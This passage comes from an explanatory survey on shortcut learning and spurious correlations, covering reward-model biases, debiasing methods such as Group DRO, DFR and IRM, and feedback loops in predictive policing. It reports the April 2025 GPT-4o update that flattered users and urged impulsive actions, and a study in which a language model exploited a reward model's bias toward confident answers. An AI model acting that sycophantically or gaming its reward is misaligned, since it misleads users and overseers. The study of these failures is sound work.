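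Such correlations are easy to find. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals were associated with one of the two outcomes, with an odds ratio of 161. Markdown headers helped predict the outcome in the factual questions, and in another part of the collection, length and formatting were typical of rejected answers. The researchers did not check whether any reward model uses these cues.

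One way to address a known bias is to remove it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model whose average score hardly changes with the length of a mathematical answer. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can make a language model exploit another. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for each token (a word or piece of a word). The strongest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 tokens, the length without a penalty, to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

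Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four cases with identical scores on the fixed set. The cases differ only in the language model that training starts from, yet the correction succeeds in some and does harm in others. To find out whether a correction succeeded, a developer has to use the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, and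 then measure other traits besides the one corrected. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to confirm that its correction succeeded.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

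OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

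OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Such trials record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. They have the same weakness as the new reward signal, because a user who enjoys flattery will rate it highly in the trial as well. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results.

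The rollout began on April 24 and finished on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

This account is the company's own early assessment. It includes no experiment in which OpenAI removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so we don't know how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode is still good evidence that user approval can fail as a measure of quality in training and in testing at the same time.

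### Whether broader pretraining helps

A model pretrained on a wide range of text should have better features available than word overlap, so it should use fewer shortcuts. RoBERTa's results support this. It has much the same design as BERT but more pretraining, and it scored 22 points higher on HANS and used fewer of the ten patterns.

RoBERTa did worse than BERT, however, when Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models to detect toxic online comments. Worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by the label and the identity mentioned in the comment, was 55.7% for RoBERTa and 59.0% for BERT. More pretraining helped against word overlap but not against the association between identity mentions and toxicity. One possible reason is that the pretraining text contains the same association, since insults often name the group they target.

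The effect of model size is also mixed. In the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, the largest OLMo-2 model had 84% accuracy on paraphrases about the usual subject, compared with 53% for the smallest. But with the original wording and a different subject, accuracy fell by 54 points in the largest model and 51 in the smallest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a test of twelve language models in which sycophancy separated into several narrower biases, each of which grew with model capacity.

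Pretraining also happens before RLHF, so it cannot correct a reward model that later favours the wrong answers. The evidence best supports the limited claim that broader pretraining reduces reliance on crude word cues. The experiments on word cues, sentence structure and memory did not test the leading commercial models of 2026, and the newest model they included was Qwen3.6-27B.

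## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

When the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs, a training algorithm cannot determine from the labels alone which of the two to use. Correcting a shortcut therefore requires extra information. Some methods need a record of which images belong to rare groups, and others need data from several places or a person who can judge edited images. Methods also differ in whether they change the examples, the loss or only part of a trained model.

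### Balancing the groups

The simplest correction gives every group the same influence. Where ERM minimises Σ p(g) · L(g), with p(g) the share of group g and L(g) its average loss, balancing replaces the shares of the K groups with equal ones:

(1/K) · Σ L(g).

A developer can balance the groups by weighting the images or by discarding images from the larger groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, the smallest group has 56 training images and the largest has 3,498. With weighting, each image in the smallest group counts about 62 times as much as one in the largest. Discarding leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795.

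Developers can give images from rare groups more weight in training or discard some images from common groups, but both methods require a group label for every training image. Weighting also tends to fail in large networks, which can memorise the rare images. Sagawa and colleagues found in their 2020 study of memorisation that discarding images worked better than weighting in such networks, even though it leaves less data for training.

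### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds in 2019, aims at the worst group directly. It looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of L(g; θ).

Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q(g) for every group. At each step it multiplies q(g) by e^(η · L(g)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. It then updates the model to reduce Σ q(g) · L(g).

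Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, and η is 0.1. Three groups have a loss of 0.2, and the fourth has a loss of 1.0. After one step, the fourth group's weight is about 0.27. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.95 after 50 steps. In practice, the group's loss falls as the model improves on it, and its weight stops growing. Unlike balancing, this procedure can also give more weight to a large group if that group is difficult.

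Memorisation is a problem here too, since a network that fits every training image has a low loss on every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early and penalised large weights strongly. Small groups usually do worse on new images than in training, so the researchers also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the smallest Waterbirds group and 0.02 for the largest. The tuned method reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average.

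Group DRO needs group labels for both the training and the validation data, and the list of groups may be incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups or Group DRO has a solution that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training. The theorem shows that harm is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. In their experiments, incomplete labels still helped. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, they gave Group DRO labels for one identity at a time, such as "Muslim". Its worst-group accuracy across all identities was 63% to 67%, compared with 48% for ordinary training.

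### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid group labels in training by using a model's mistakes in their place. The method (JTT) has two stages:

1. Train a model by ERM for a short time and list the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model from the start, counting each listed example several times.

The first stage has to be short. After one pass through Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 classified images much as a rule based only on the background would, so its mistakes were mostly the exceptions, images whose background doesn't match the bird. After 300 passes it made no mistakes on the training images, so the list would have been empty. If the first model followed the background rule exactly, the list would contain all 240 exceptions, and counting each one 19 times would give them about the same total weight as the 4,555 matching images.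 But the list will also contain mislabelled and unusually difficult images, which the second stage then emphasises too.

The developer must still choose how long the first stage lasts and how often to repeat the mistakes, and Liu and colleagues chose with the help of group labels in the validation data. Gourabathina and colleagues ran JTT without those labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including the result of their own method, MARLA:

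| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no group labels | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| JTT, no group labels | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% |
| JTT, group labels in validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| MARLA, no group labels | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% |

Without group labels, JTT was barely better than ERM on Waterbirds and worse on the other two datasets. The figures with group labels come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of the 33-point drop on CelebA.

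MARLA also starts from a model's mistakes, but it weights each example by the degree of error, giving more weight when the model assigned less probability to the correct label. It then finds the few directions in the network's internal representation along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and adjusts the output only along those directions. This assumes that the mistakes have something in common. Any errors in the model's probabilities also carry over into the weights, so wrong labels can harm MARLA's results as they harm JTT's.

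### Deep Feature Reweighting

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to detect the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) test this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), first trains a network by ERM. It then retrains only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

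DFR, which retrains only the last layer, reached 92.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, slightly more than Group DRO. The earlier layers must therefore have already learned the features needed to recognise the bird. This is strong evidence that the network's reliance on the shortcut in this dataset comes largely from how it weights its features. The same conclusion does not follow for every dataset, and DFR cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

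The balanced dataset should consist of images that the network has not trained on. Otherwise the network may already classify all of them correctly, which leaves almost no loss for the retraining to reduce. The smallest group limits the size of the dataset, because every group must contribute the same number of images.

### Whether simple balancing is enough

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that ERM on balanced classes or groups performed about as well on the usual benchmarks as the more complex Group DRO and JTT. They also found that group labels were more useful for choosing between models than for training them, which is consistent with the JTT results above.

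More recent results largely support the case for balancing. Fazla and Hashemi report the following worst-group accuracies, where "coloured digits" is a dataset in which colour fits the label in 99.5% of images:

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced classes | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| ERM, balanced groups | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
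| Group DRO | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| DFR | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |

MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two more image datasets. Group balancing outperformed Group DRO on three of the four datasets and came within two points of it on the other, although the differences on MetaShift are smaller than the variation between runs. The Group DRO and DFR results for the two datasets on the left come from earlier papers, so the researchers ran all the compared methods themselves only on the two on the right.

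Training on a random, group-balanced tenth of the images scored even higher on Waterbirds (92.7%) and UrbanCars-B (84.0%), but lower on the other two datasets. The researchers' own method also keeps a tenth of the images but chooses them without group labels. It trains one model to exaggerate the shortcut and a second to learn what the first leaves unexplained, then selects images using both models' losses. It scored 91.9%, 83.4%, 79.4% and 84.3% on the four datasets, in table order.

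The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group in the 2019 experiments, 69.1% in those of Gourabathina and colleagues, and 81.2% here with balanced classes. A method that reaches 90% could therefore be reported as an improvement of 30 points or 9, depending on which ERM result is used for comparison.

### Invariant risk minimisation

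Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces group labels with environments, which are sets of data collected under different conditions, such as at different hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A core feature should relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while a spurious one should not. IRM therefore aims to learn a representation on which one final classifier is optimal in every environment.

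That condition is difficult to impose exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss. Let f be the model's score, R_e(f) its average loss in environment e, and w a number that multiplies every score. IRM minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · D_e² ],

where D_e is the derivative of R_e(w · f) with respect to w, taken at w = 1. If making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in some environment, then D_e is not zero there and the model pays a penalty. The constant λ sets how much this matters.

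"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on Coloured MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, but it is reversed at random for 25% of the images. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A rule that uses only colour therefore scores 85% in training and 10% in the test, while one that identifies every digit correctly by its shape scores 75% in both.

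The penalty is higher for the colour rule than for the shape rule. When ERM can use only colour, the best score for the pooled training data is ±1.73, the log-odds of 85%. This score is too large in magnitude for the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and too small for the other, so the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. The best score from shape is ±1.10 in both environments, so its penalty is zero. But the colour rule has a total loss of 0.85, compared with 1.12 for shape, so λ must be greater than about 19 for the shape rule to have the lower loss once the penalty is included.

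In an experiment on coloured digits, empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy in training but only 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model trained on the same digits without colour reached 73.0% in the test, so IRM recovered most of the accuracy possible from shape alone.

Coloured MNIST is a favourable case for IRM, with one spurious feature and two environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that IRM can fail in a linear setting unless there are more environments than dimensions of spurious variation. With ten such dimensions, a developer might need data from eleven hospitals. For nonlinear models, they construct solutions that have almost no IRM penalty but behave like an ERM model when the test data differ enough from the training data.

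*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for unfamiliar environments, including IRM, on seven datasets with equal tuning effort. None beat well-tuned ERM by more than about one point on average. On the paper's version of Coloured MNIST, IRM's advantage nearly disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using data from the training environments. It returned when they used data from the test environment, which a developer would not normally have.

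Later results are mixed. Gourabathina and colleagues found that on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, IRM with race labels raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 71.4%, about as much as Group DRO did. On a registry of heart patients, IRM without group labels scored 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for ERM. So the early finding that ERM matches other methods does not always hold for worst-group accuracy, but IRM does not reliably beat ERM either.

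### Adding counterfactual examples

A developer can also create the missing examples instead of changing the loss. Counterfactual augmentation changes the spurious feature in an example, keeps the label and adds the result to the training data. For Waterbirds, this would mean pasting more gulls onto forest backgrounds. LISA is a simpler, related method. Ye and colleagues describe it as blending pairs of examples that have either the same label but different settings, or the same setting but different labels. Counterfactual augmentation requires the developer to know which feature to change, and LISA requires them to know which setting each example came from.

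Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) lets the model reveal the feature. Bender, Anders and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise smiles by a bold watermark that appears mostly on pictures of smiling people. CFKD works as follows:

1. An image generator makes the smallest realistic change that turns the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling".
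2. A teacher, normally a human expert, looks at the edited picture.
3. If the mouth has changed, the teacher agrees with the new answer, and CFKD discards the picture.
4. If only the watermark has changed, the teacher still sees someone who is not smiling. CFKD adds the picture to the training data with that label.
5. The developer retrains the classifier on the larger dataset.

The added pictures belong to the group that was rare, in which the person is not smiling but the picture has a bold watermark. CFKD can therefore work even when that group is empty, unlike the group methods. It needs a generator that can make realistic changes and a teacher who can judge them, and it takes much more computation than the other methods.

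### The TU Berlin comparison

Delzer and Bender, at the Technical University of Berlin, compared CFKD with four other methods under deliberately difficult conditions. Bender is the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD, and both worked on a later paper about it.

They used five image tasks:

- Squares: tell whether a small square is dark or bright. The brightness of the background is the shortcut.
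- Smiling: recognise smiles in CelebA photographs. The shortcut is how bold a watermark is.
- Blond: recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. The shortcut is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles: judge the maturity of ovarian follicles by their layers of cells. The shortcut is their size.

Each task except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, which left two rare groups. The asymmetric version had one rare group. Each rare group had eight training and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in all. For each version, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from random weights by ERM, then applied every method to that network.

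P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both use images with and without the shortcut, all from one class, to find the direction in which the shortcut moves the network's internal representation. P-ClArC then replaces the component of every image's representation along that direction with the average for images without the shortcut. RR-ClArC instead adds a penalty when the output is sensitive to movement in that direction. Delzer and Bender classify these two methods and CFKD as explanation-based.

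The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups in percent, with worst-group accuracy in brackets. Group DRO, DFR and both ClArC methods had the true group labels. The last row is the mean of the nine rows above it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
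| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
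| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |
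| Mean | 64.7 (22.3) | 68.8 (35.8) | 71.3 (48.4) | 75.2 (47.9) | 78.9 (60.5) | 84.1 (63.4) |

The explanation-based methods generally outperformed the others. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second highest in two more. Its lead over RR-ClArC was much smaller in worst-group accuracy, with a mean of 63.4% compared with 60.5%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not find out why, because they lacked the expert knowledge of tissue needed to tell whether the edited images were right.

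The conditions also favoured CFKD in some respects. Its teacher was not a human expert but a second network trained on a version of the data with equal groups, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it started from one that had already fitted most of its training images. DFR had no held-out images and retrained on 32 images from the original training set, nearly all of which the network already classified correctly. DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. The study is good evidence that DFR and Group DRO struggle with eight rare examples, but it does not contradict their results on datasets with hundreds.

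Real datasets rarely come with group labels, so the researchers repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. For the other five, this table shows average group accuracy with true labels and then with SpRAy labels:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
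| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most scores fell, and on Follicles RR-ClArC ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for Squares but poor elsewhere. In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the group of people who were not smiling but had a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. In symmetric Camelyon17, it grouped images by whether they had a black bar across them, not by hospital. Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never succeeded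 and the researchers had to plot the results and outline the clusters by hand.

### Choosing a model with too few rare examples

Some of the scores in the last table rose when the labels got worse, which suggests that chance affected the results. Delzer and Bender attribute much of this chance effect to model selection. A developer usually trains many versions of a model with different settings and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Ordinary validation accuracy is useless for choosing between versions when the validation data contain the shortcut. The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares scored 97.5% on its validation images, but its average group accuracy on the test images was 51.1%.

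The researchers therefore selected models by average group accuracy. But with two validation images in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. A model that classifies 30% of a rare group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries 20 such models with independent results, there is an 85% chance that at least one will get both right.

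Selecting models on validation data lowered some of the reported results. In asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest with P-ClArC applied near the start of the network, while test accuracy was highest with it in the middle. On Follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6%. It would have scored 81.1% with a different method of calculating the shortcut's direction, but that version did worse on the validation data. With SpRAy labels on symmetric Smiling, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%, although another of the 20 best candidates would have scored about as well as the model selected with true labels.

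RR-ClArC has the most settings to choose, so chance can affect the choice more. Group DRO and DFR have few, and the researchers think this made Group DRO's results more consistent. CFKD selects settings without group labels, using the share of edited pictures for which the teacher agrees with the classifier's new answer. This measure depends on the quality of the teacher and the edits, but it doesn't require many rare validation images.

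### When removing a feature costs accuracy

Fazla and Hashemi found that balancing the groups in Waterbirds did not lower average accuracy, which was 98.2% with balanced groups and 98.0% with only the classes balanced. The bird is enough to identify its class, so a model that stops using the background loses little accuracy.

In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy from 85% to 75% on new images that resemble the pooled training data, but raises it from 10% to 75% in the test environment. Using only colour is more accurate than using only shape whenever colour matches the label in more than 75% of new images. The developer therefore cannot decide from the training data alone whether to remove the feature, because the answer depends on where the model will be used.

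Average accuracy can also fall because retraining gives rare classes more weight. On CheXpert, Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the classifier on balanced classes, without group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.6%, and average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.3%. DFR gave almost the same results, so both changes probably came mostly from giving rare diagnoses more weight rather than from removing a shortcut.

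Some corrections remove useful information along with shortcuts. P-ClArC removes a direction from every image regardless of class, but Delzer and Bender point out that a feature can be misleading for one class and a valid sign of another.

A non-causal feature can still be worth keeping, like the hour of a blood test in the Boston records. Removing the hour from the model would reduce accuracy at a hospital that keeps its testing routine, but the hospital should remove it before sending the model to a hospital with a different routine.

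## When decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

Balancing the groups or retraining a network's last layer changes how a model uses existing data. Neither method can supply an outcome that an earlier decision prevented anyone from recording, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

### Five places where a loop can close

Pagan and colleagues distinguish five types of feedback loop:

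- **Sampling loop:** the decision changes who turns up next. People whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it, so it receives fewer recordings of those accents.
- **Individual loop:** the decision changes the person, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions.
- **Feature loop:** the decision changes a measurement of the person. A borrower who receives a loan and repays it gets a higher credit score.
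- **Model loop:** the decision determines which cases enter the data used to train or test the next model.
- **Outcome loop:** the decision changes the outcome before anyone records it. A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

A feedback loop can correct a model's overly optimistic predictions while preserving its overly pessimistic ones. Suppose a lender grants loans to anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 15%. Bakers and florists both default 10% of the time, but the lender's model predicts 5% for bakers and 20% for florists. The lender grants loans to the bakers, sees 10% of them default and corrects its estimate. It refuses the florists, so it gets no data on whether they would default and keeps its estimate of 20%.

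### Selective labels

The florists' outcomes are missing because the lender records repayment only for the loans it grants, a problem called selective labels. Employers have the same problem. They can compare a hiring model's predictions only with the performance of the people they hired, so they can identify bad hires but not the good applicants they turned away.

Selective labels can also make a model too optimistic if the people who made the earlier decisions knew something that is not in the file. Suppose 500 applicants have low credit scores. A loan officer approves the 100 who can show a signed work contract, but nobody enters the contract in the file. Of these 100, 10% default, while 40% of the other 400 would have defaulted.

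The file now shows a default rate of 10% for people with low scores. A model trained on it might approve all 500, and 170 of them (34%) would default. A held-out test drawn from the same 100 loans would not reveal the problem. Once the model started approving these applicants, though, their defaults would enter the record and the lender could correct the model.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and some of those records depend on earlier patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Officers can discover incidents only where they are sent, so discovered incidents are selective labels.

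Most of the research concerns PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used. Its published algorithm divides a city into small boxes and borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a box at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the box's background rate and the sum runs over its past recorded incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the prediction, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the predicted rate by 0.02 crimes per day at first and by half as much a week later, which adds up to 0.2 expected crimes in total. A crime that nobody records has no effect on the prediction.

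The algorithm uses no data on race, and according to The Markup (2021), the company says this "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California, in their 2016 article *To Predict and Serve?*. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city.

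Isaac (2018) recounts in *Human in the Loop* that the estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across Oakland, but the police had recorded drug crime mainly in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. Because the algorithm followed the police records, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times that rate.

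In this first result, bias in the records passes into the predictions without a feedback loop. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that each targeted box had a 20% chance of additional crimes being discovered there that day, and fed these crimes back into the algorithm. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the boxes it had already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found extra crime, but not how much extra crime real patrols find.

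Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the two chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison. Isaac added that in emails to the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, a PredPol lobbyist included drug crime among the crimes the company predicted.

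Another objection was that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crimes occur. HRDAG replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. This only partly supports the comparison, since a party or a nightclub may be far from a user's home. But the feedback result does not depend on the map because, as HRDAG points out, the loop would make the records unrepresentative even if they started out representative.

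### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a simple model. A town has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the corresponding area. An officer who sees a crime there adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the town's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

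Suppose first that a patrol is equally likely to find crime in either area, so the right split is 50:50. If the urn starts with a red balls and b black balls, the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from the distribution Beta(a, b), whose density at x is proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1).

The crime rate does not appear in this formula. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, including 90:10. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A has 61.6% of the starting records, and its long-run share will be within about three percentage points of that in 95% of cases. The long-run split therefore depends largely on chance when there are few starting records, but stays close to the starting split when there are many. If the officer chose an area by tossing a fair coin instead, the new records would split evenly and eventually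 outnumber the old ones.

If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Suppose patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn is half A and half B, new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, which is correct. But once the urn has that ratio, patrols also visit B more often, and new balls arrive in the ratio 100 to 121. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so the urn never settles at the correct ratio. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B.

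This drift can take a very long time. In this example, the ratio of A's records to B's roughly halves only when B's records have multiplied about 2,000-fold (2¹¹). The drift is faster if the rates are further apart. It is also faster if the system discards old records, because each new ball then makes up more of the total.

Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and used the estimated numbers of daily drug-use incidents, 3.69 and 2.82, as the true crime rates. The first area's correct share of patrols is

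3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7%.

Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, which imitated PredPol's limited memory. When only discovered incidents counted in the urn, the simulations converged on sending all patrols to the first area. The same happened when the first area was paired with a random one that had only seven recorded incidents, where the first area's correct share of patrols was 61.0%.

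### How much residents' reports help

A real police force also receives reports from areas it does not patrol. In the urn, let w_d and w_r be the weights on discovered and reported incidents, which add up to 1. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which patrols discover incidents in the two areas, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. The long-run share x of patrols in A then solves

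Δ · x² − (Δ + R) · x + w_r · r_A = 0,

where Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) and R = w_r(r_A + r_B).

Suppose both kinds of incident occur in proportion to true crime and have equal weight. For the two Oakland areas, Δ is −0.435, R is 3.255, and the equation becomes

−0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599, so the first area gets 59.9% of patrols. Solving the equation for other weights gives:

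| Weight on residents' reports | First area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

With equal weights, the error is about 3 percentage points instead of 43. As Ensign and colleagues stress, reports cannot remove the loop's effect entirely, but in this example they remove more than nine tenths of it. The urn model is simpler than PredPol, however. When the researchers simulated PredPol itself, it seemed susceptible to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

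The calculation also assumes that residents of both areas report the same share of crime. If residents of the first Oakland area reported only half the share that residents of the second did, a system that used reports alone would give the first area 39.6% of patrols instead of 56.7%, a bias that involves no feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report a smaller share of crime.

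### Discarding some of the records

Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if its colour differs from the first. The police therefore discard a larger share of the incidents they discover in areas they patrol more often.

For example, suppose crime is equally common in both areas, the police patrol A on 90 days and B on 10, and they discover one incident per day. The raw record shows 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The repair discards 90% of the incidents in A and 10% of those in B, which leaves nine in each. In general, if A's share of patrols is x, the expected numbers of new records are in the ratio

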